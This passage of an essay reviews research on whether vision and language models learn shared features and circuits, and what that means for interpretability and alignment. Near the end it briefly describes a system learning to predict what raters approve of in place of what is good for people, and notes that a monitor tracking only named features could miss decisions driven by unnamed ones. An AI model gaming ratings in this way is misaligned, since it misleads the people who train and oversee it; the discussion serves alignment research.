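Does the shared part grow as models grow? Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search with models of up to 5 billion parameters from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, which learned from captions, self-distillation and masked images respectively. They used 50,000 images and a stricter rule, under which two neurons match only if each is the other's single closest. The number of shared neurons followed

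$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many shared ones, so their share of the total drops to a third. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. A network has more features than neurons, so only the most important features have a neuron mostly to themselves, and the others share neurons in mixtures that differ between networks. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of cleanly represented features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ for $N$ neurons. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7, so doubling the number of clean features takes about 3.2 times as many neurons.

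This explanation assumes that networks trained on the same data have the same ranked list of features, so it can't be evidence that they do. It does suggest that the shrinking share is less worrying than it sounds, because two models may hold the same feature spread over many neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss it.

DINOv3 was an exception, as its number of shared neurons did not grow steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is Gram anchoring, an extra constraint in its training. If they are right, the constraint that protects DINOv3's object grouping may also make its individual neurons harder to match with those of other models.

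Sparse autoencoders can compare models without relying on single neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer together. Each model had its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own version of the dictionary, $D^{(i)}$. At every step, the procedure picked one model at random, turned its activations $A^{(i)}$ into concepts, and used those concepts to reconstruct the activations of all three:

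$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \left\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \right\rVert_F$$

The loss is low only if the concepts found in one model also describe the others.

More than 1,000 of the concepts were active about equally often in all three models. The models could still differ in which patches activated a concept, so the researchers also counted how often all three responded to the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened in 50% to 80% of the cases in which one model responded. Over a wider set, the proportion was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the supervised model and 27% for DINOv2.

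Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most widely shared concepts are the most important, with a correlation of 0.63 between how often a concept fires in all three models at once and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a concept that is rarely active can't fire jointly very often, and its average contribution will usually be small too.

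A comparison with separately trained autoencoders is less encouraging. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one on each model and looked in it for the shared concepts, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found 38% of the concepts for the supervised model, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, so most of the shared concepts had no close counterpart in a dictionary trained on one model alone. They take this to mean that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. It could also mean that the joint loss pushes the dictionary towards whatever can be made to fit all three models. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also vary between runs on a single model, so the missing control is a comparison between two separate runs on, say, DINOv2.

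Only DINOv2 had concepts for converging perspective lines, the tilt of a view and the top faces of boxes. This fits its training method, which compares different views of a scene.

### The same feature in a different place

Even when two models share a feature, a probe that finds it in one can fail to find it cleanly in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that networks trained from different random starting points learn the same features only up to a rotation. Suppose one network represents dog along (1, 0) and sunlight along (0, 1), and another represents them along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is the same pair rotated. A dog probe copied from the first network to the second will pick up 0.6 of the dog signal and −0.8 of the sunlight signal. If the probe is corrected for the rotation, it will work perfectly.

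Rotation doesn't change the angles between tokens, so it doesn't change their affinities either. Researchers can therefore compare two models' Gram matrices without first aligning the models, which makes object grouping unusually easy to transfer. Probes for other features need that alignment first, and the study predicts that once it is done, tools that work on activations will transfer better than findings about particular weights.

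The depth of a feature can also change with the training objective. *IRIS* (2026) looked for units that respond to edges of a particular orientation, as many cells in the primary visual cortex do. It found them, with similarly sharp tuning, in models from five kinds of training, but the layers where they appeared differed. In the DINO family, the selectivity lasted until about 60% of the way through the network. In AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence, it collapsed within the first tenth. MAE kept the most selective units in its late layers. A researcher who checked only the matching layer of another model could wrongly conclude that the feature was missing.

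Transfer can be uneven. For example, Singal found the same-object signal close to chance in MAE's tokens, although MAE's attention heads separate individual objects well. A researcher who used only the token probe would have given up too early.

### Features without names

Interpretability researchers also hope that human words will fit what vision models represent. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this on the widest range of models so far. They showed 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories, and for each model made a table of how similarly it represents each pair of pictures. They then broke each table down into 50 dimensions, with every picture having a weight of zero or more on each. One dimension might give high weights to animals, another to red things.

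To measure how widely a dimension recurs, they paired the dimensions of every two models one to one for the best overall match, then averaged each dimension's similarity to its partners. After a correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same model gave a typical ceiling of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the possible agreement.

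People then looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. Among the least shared dimensions, 78% had no recognisable theme. Among the most shared, only 4% had none, and 80% had a theme that involved a kind of object or another concept. The judgements were noisy, with a typical rater agreeing with the majority two thirds of the time, but noise can't produce a gap that large.

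A dimension with a clear meaning is more likely to recur in other models, which makes it more reasonable to reuse a named feature. But named features probably won't account for a whole model, because removing a little-shared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a widely shared one. Interpretability researchers who study only named features will therefore see models as more alike and easier to interpret than they are.

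No single factor among architecture, training objective and data explained how many shared dimensions a model had, but narrow training seemed to reduce sharing. Among 25 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs for different tasks, average scores were between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored higher than those trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise. Wentworth's claim that convergence needs fairly general goals predicts something like this. However, the pictures all showed everyday objects, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 162 models were built for tasks people find useful.

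Better tools may let us name some features that now seem nameless. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes hundreds of concepts that appear only on DINOv2's register tokens, which don't correspond to any image patch. These concepts track things like motion blur, lighting and lens distortion, which we have words for, though few people would have listed them in advance.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) describes a language model that places words along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split that curve into 23 features. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor" and human evolutionary history, and none mentioned rhyme. The method had broken a human concept into pieces that looked alien.

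Fel and colleagues suspect a similar problem in vision. Each attention head blends value vectors and the heads' outputs are summed, so a token could be a sum of several blends. It might lie near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. On this view a concept is a bounded region around a typical example, and moving a token far enough in the "rabbit" direction would take it outside anything the network normally represents.

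Wentworth expects that humans will be capable of using even unfamiliar AI concepts, at least until systems have enough hardware to handle concepts too large for a human brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a related idea as an open conjecture. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They argue that interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true, but this isn't evidence that it is true.

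### Does the same circuit compute it?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that matches the model's intermediate steps. The distinction applies to comparisons between models too, because two networks may arrive at the same feature by different steps.

Evidence from language models suggests that attention heads often differ between training runs of the same architecture. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each architecture repeatedly from different random starting points, making 50 copies of each of the smaller ones. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention weights were most similar. In one eight-layer architecture, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end.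 The running total of the layers' outputs was much more stable than the heads. A stronger penalty on large weights made the heads more stable, so the variation depends partly on training choices.

In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the network than the stable ones. This complicates research that assigns a function to a single head, such as the BEiT head that Arnold and Gröbner linked to convexity. That head is in the first layer, where the language models agreed most, but researchers should not expect the head with the same number to do the same job in a retrained BEiT. The eye-tracking study of DINO is more encouraging. Its 24 face heads came from 12 networks, so this type of head recurred even if its position varied.

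Models from different families can differ even more. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how language models compare two numbers. Qwen models of every size used much the same circuit, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared earlier and was spread over many components.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) provides the best evidence for shared circuits in vision. It trained a single set of features to describe the computation of two large vision models across all their layers, and cut it down to the features needed for each class. Typically a few hundred shared features per pair were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. This goes well beyond showing that both models contain a rabbit feature. But the method looks for a common description, which may predict both models' answers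 while leaving out steps on which they differ.

Even within one model, the circuit researchers find can depend on how they extract it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted circuits from CLIP several times with different random seeds and got different connections, although a large subset recurred and agreement improved with more images. An apparent difference between two models' circuits is therefore evidence that the models differ only if it is larger than the difference between two extractions from a single model.

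### From objects to values

Much of the interest in natural abstractions among alignment researchers comes from the hope that a powerful system would learn human values in the course of learning to predict the world. Later training could then simply point the system at those values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers this possibility and puts the chance that AI ends up aligned this way, without special effort, at about 10%.

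The 2021 LessWrong summary of the hypothesis reported that Wentworth gave a probability of about 70% that many predictive systems will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He corrected this in the comments, saying the estimate concerned the natural abstraction hypothesis itself and the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about. He had since raised it to 85% or more, but was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction.

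Caring about a dog's welfare is a value that takes the dog as an input. But a system can represent the dog, and even its pain, without representing how heavily the owner weighs that pain against the cost of a vet.

Objects are probably the easiest case for convergence, because redundant parts that move together give them a clear boundary. Values have no comparable boundary. The summary points out that they are a property of people and seem hard to infer from behaviour without the inside view that people have of one another. They also vary between cultures, and Wentworth says this kind of argument is his main reason for doubting that values themselves are natural. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence about dogs and lawns and reasonably conclude nothing about fairness.

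The reply is that cultures can argue about values only because they share concepts. Two people who disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety must both have some concept of liberty. On this view, values can vary even if the concepts they depend on are natural, and the variation may be evidence that those concepts are natural. There is also some evidence that models share concepts other than physical objects. In the language models that Dravid and colleagues studied, the shared neurons in larger models responded more to specialised material such as code and mathematics. The researchers used one of these neurons to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixture of programming languages, and its selection was almost exactly right, scoring 0.98 out of 1. A neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

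The reply works for inputs but doesn't address how they are weighted. Even for inputs, vision models give evidence only about things a photograph can show, such as people, animals and food, not about concepts like consent. JavaScript is abstract, but unlike consent, it has exact rules, and people wrote every example of it.

Language models will have a concept of liberty whether or not it is natural, because they learned from people who write about it. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to locate the concept today. Naturalness matters when a system has to apply the concept to situations that its training text doesn't cover. If the concept tracks real structure in human affairs, the system should extend it roughly as people would, but if it was only copied from human usage, the system might apply it unpredictably.

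Wentworth also gave his path a 10% to 20% chance of leading to alignment even if the system did represent human values simply. Multiplied by 70%, that gives 7% to 14%, in line with his overall figure. One obstacle is that later training relies on data about values, such as people's ratings, and a system may learn to predict the ratings instead. "What raters approve of" may be just as easy to represent as "what is good for people".

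### What to do under each answer

Suppose a researcher has found a "person" feature in DINOv2 and wants to use its counterpart in SigLIP to monitor whether a delivery robot notices pedestrians. How much she needs to check that counterpart first depends on how far the two models converge.

If convergence is strong, a researcher studying a new model should start from a catalogue of known features and look for each one, which takes much less work than starting from nothing. A missing feature would then be a warning about the model. She would still need to intervene before relying on a match, because a model can contain a feature without using it. For a robot that uses SigLIP, she could match a known feature to one in SigLIP on one set of images, fix the match, and test it on others. Then she could remove the feature from SigLIP and see whether the robot's detection of people gets worse than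 when she removes a random component of the same size. If detection falls from 90% to 60% without the feature but only to 88% without the random component, the robot depends on the feature. If it falls to 60% both times, she has learned only that removing a component of that size hurts detection.

How a researcher intervenes also matters. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley, and found that the network represented the car's position along a curve. Moving the network's activity along the curve made the predicted car slide smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the predicted image or made the car jump to another place. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the researcher changed the activity in the wrong way, and she should try staying within the range of activity that real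 images produce before discarding the feature.

If models share information but arrange it differently, an interpretability researcher should expect to do more work for each model. She would search every layer, fit a rotation between two models before copying a probe from one to the other, and treat an attention head's number or a single weight as specific to one network. If the budget allows, it would also be worth training a second copy of the same model to measure how much variation comes from chance.

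If convergence stops at physical things, a researcher's success with pedestrians shouldn't make her more confident about a feature labelled "harm" or "honesty". She would have to test such a feature directly on cases that fit only the concept or only a likely substitute, such as an honest answer that raters dislike.

If convergence is weak, a researcher should start with the features the model actually has, including those without names, and measure how much of its behaviour they account for. A monitor that watches only the named features could show no problem while the model's decisions depend on unnamed ones.
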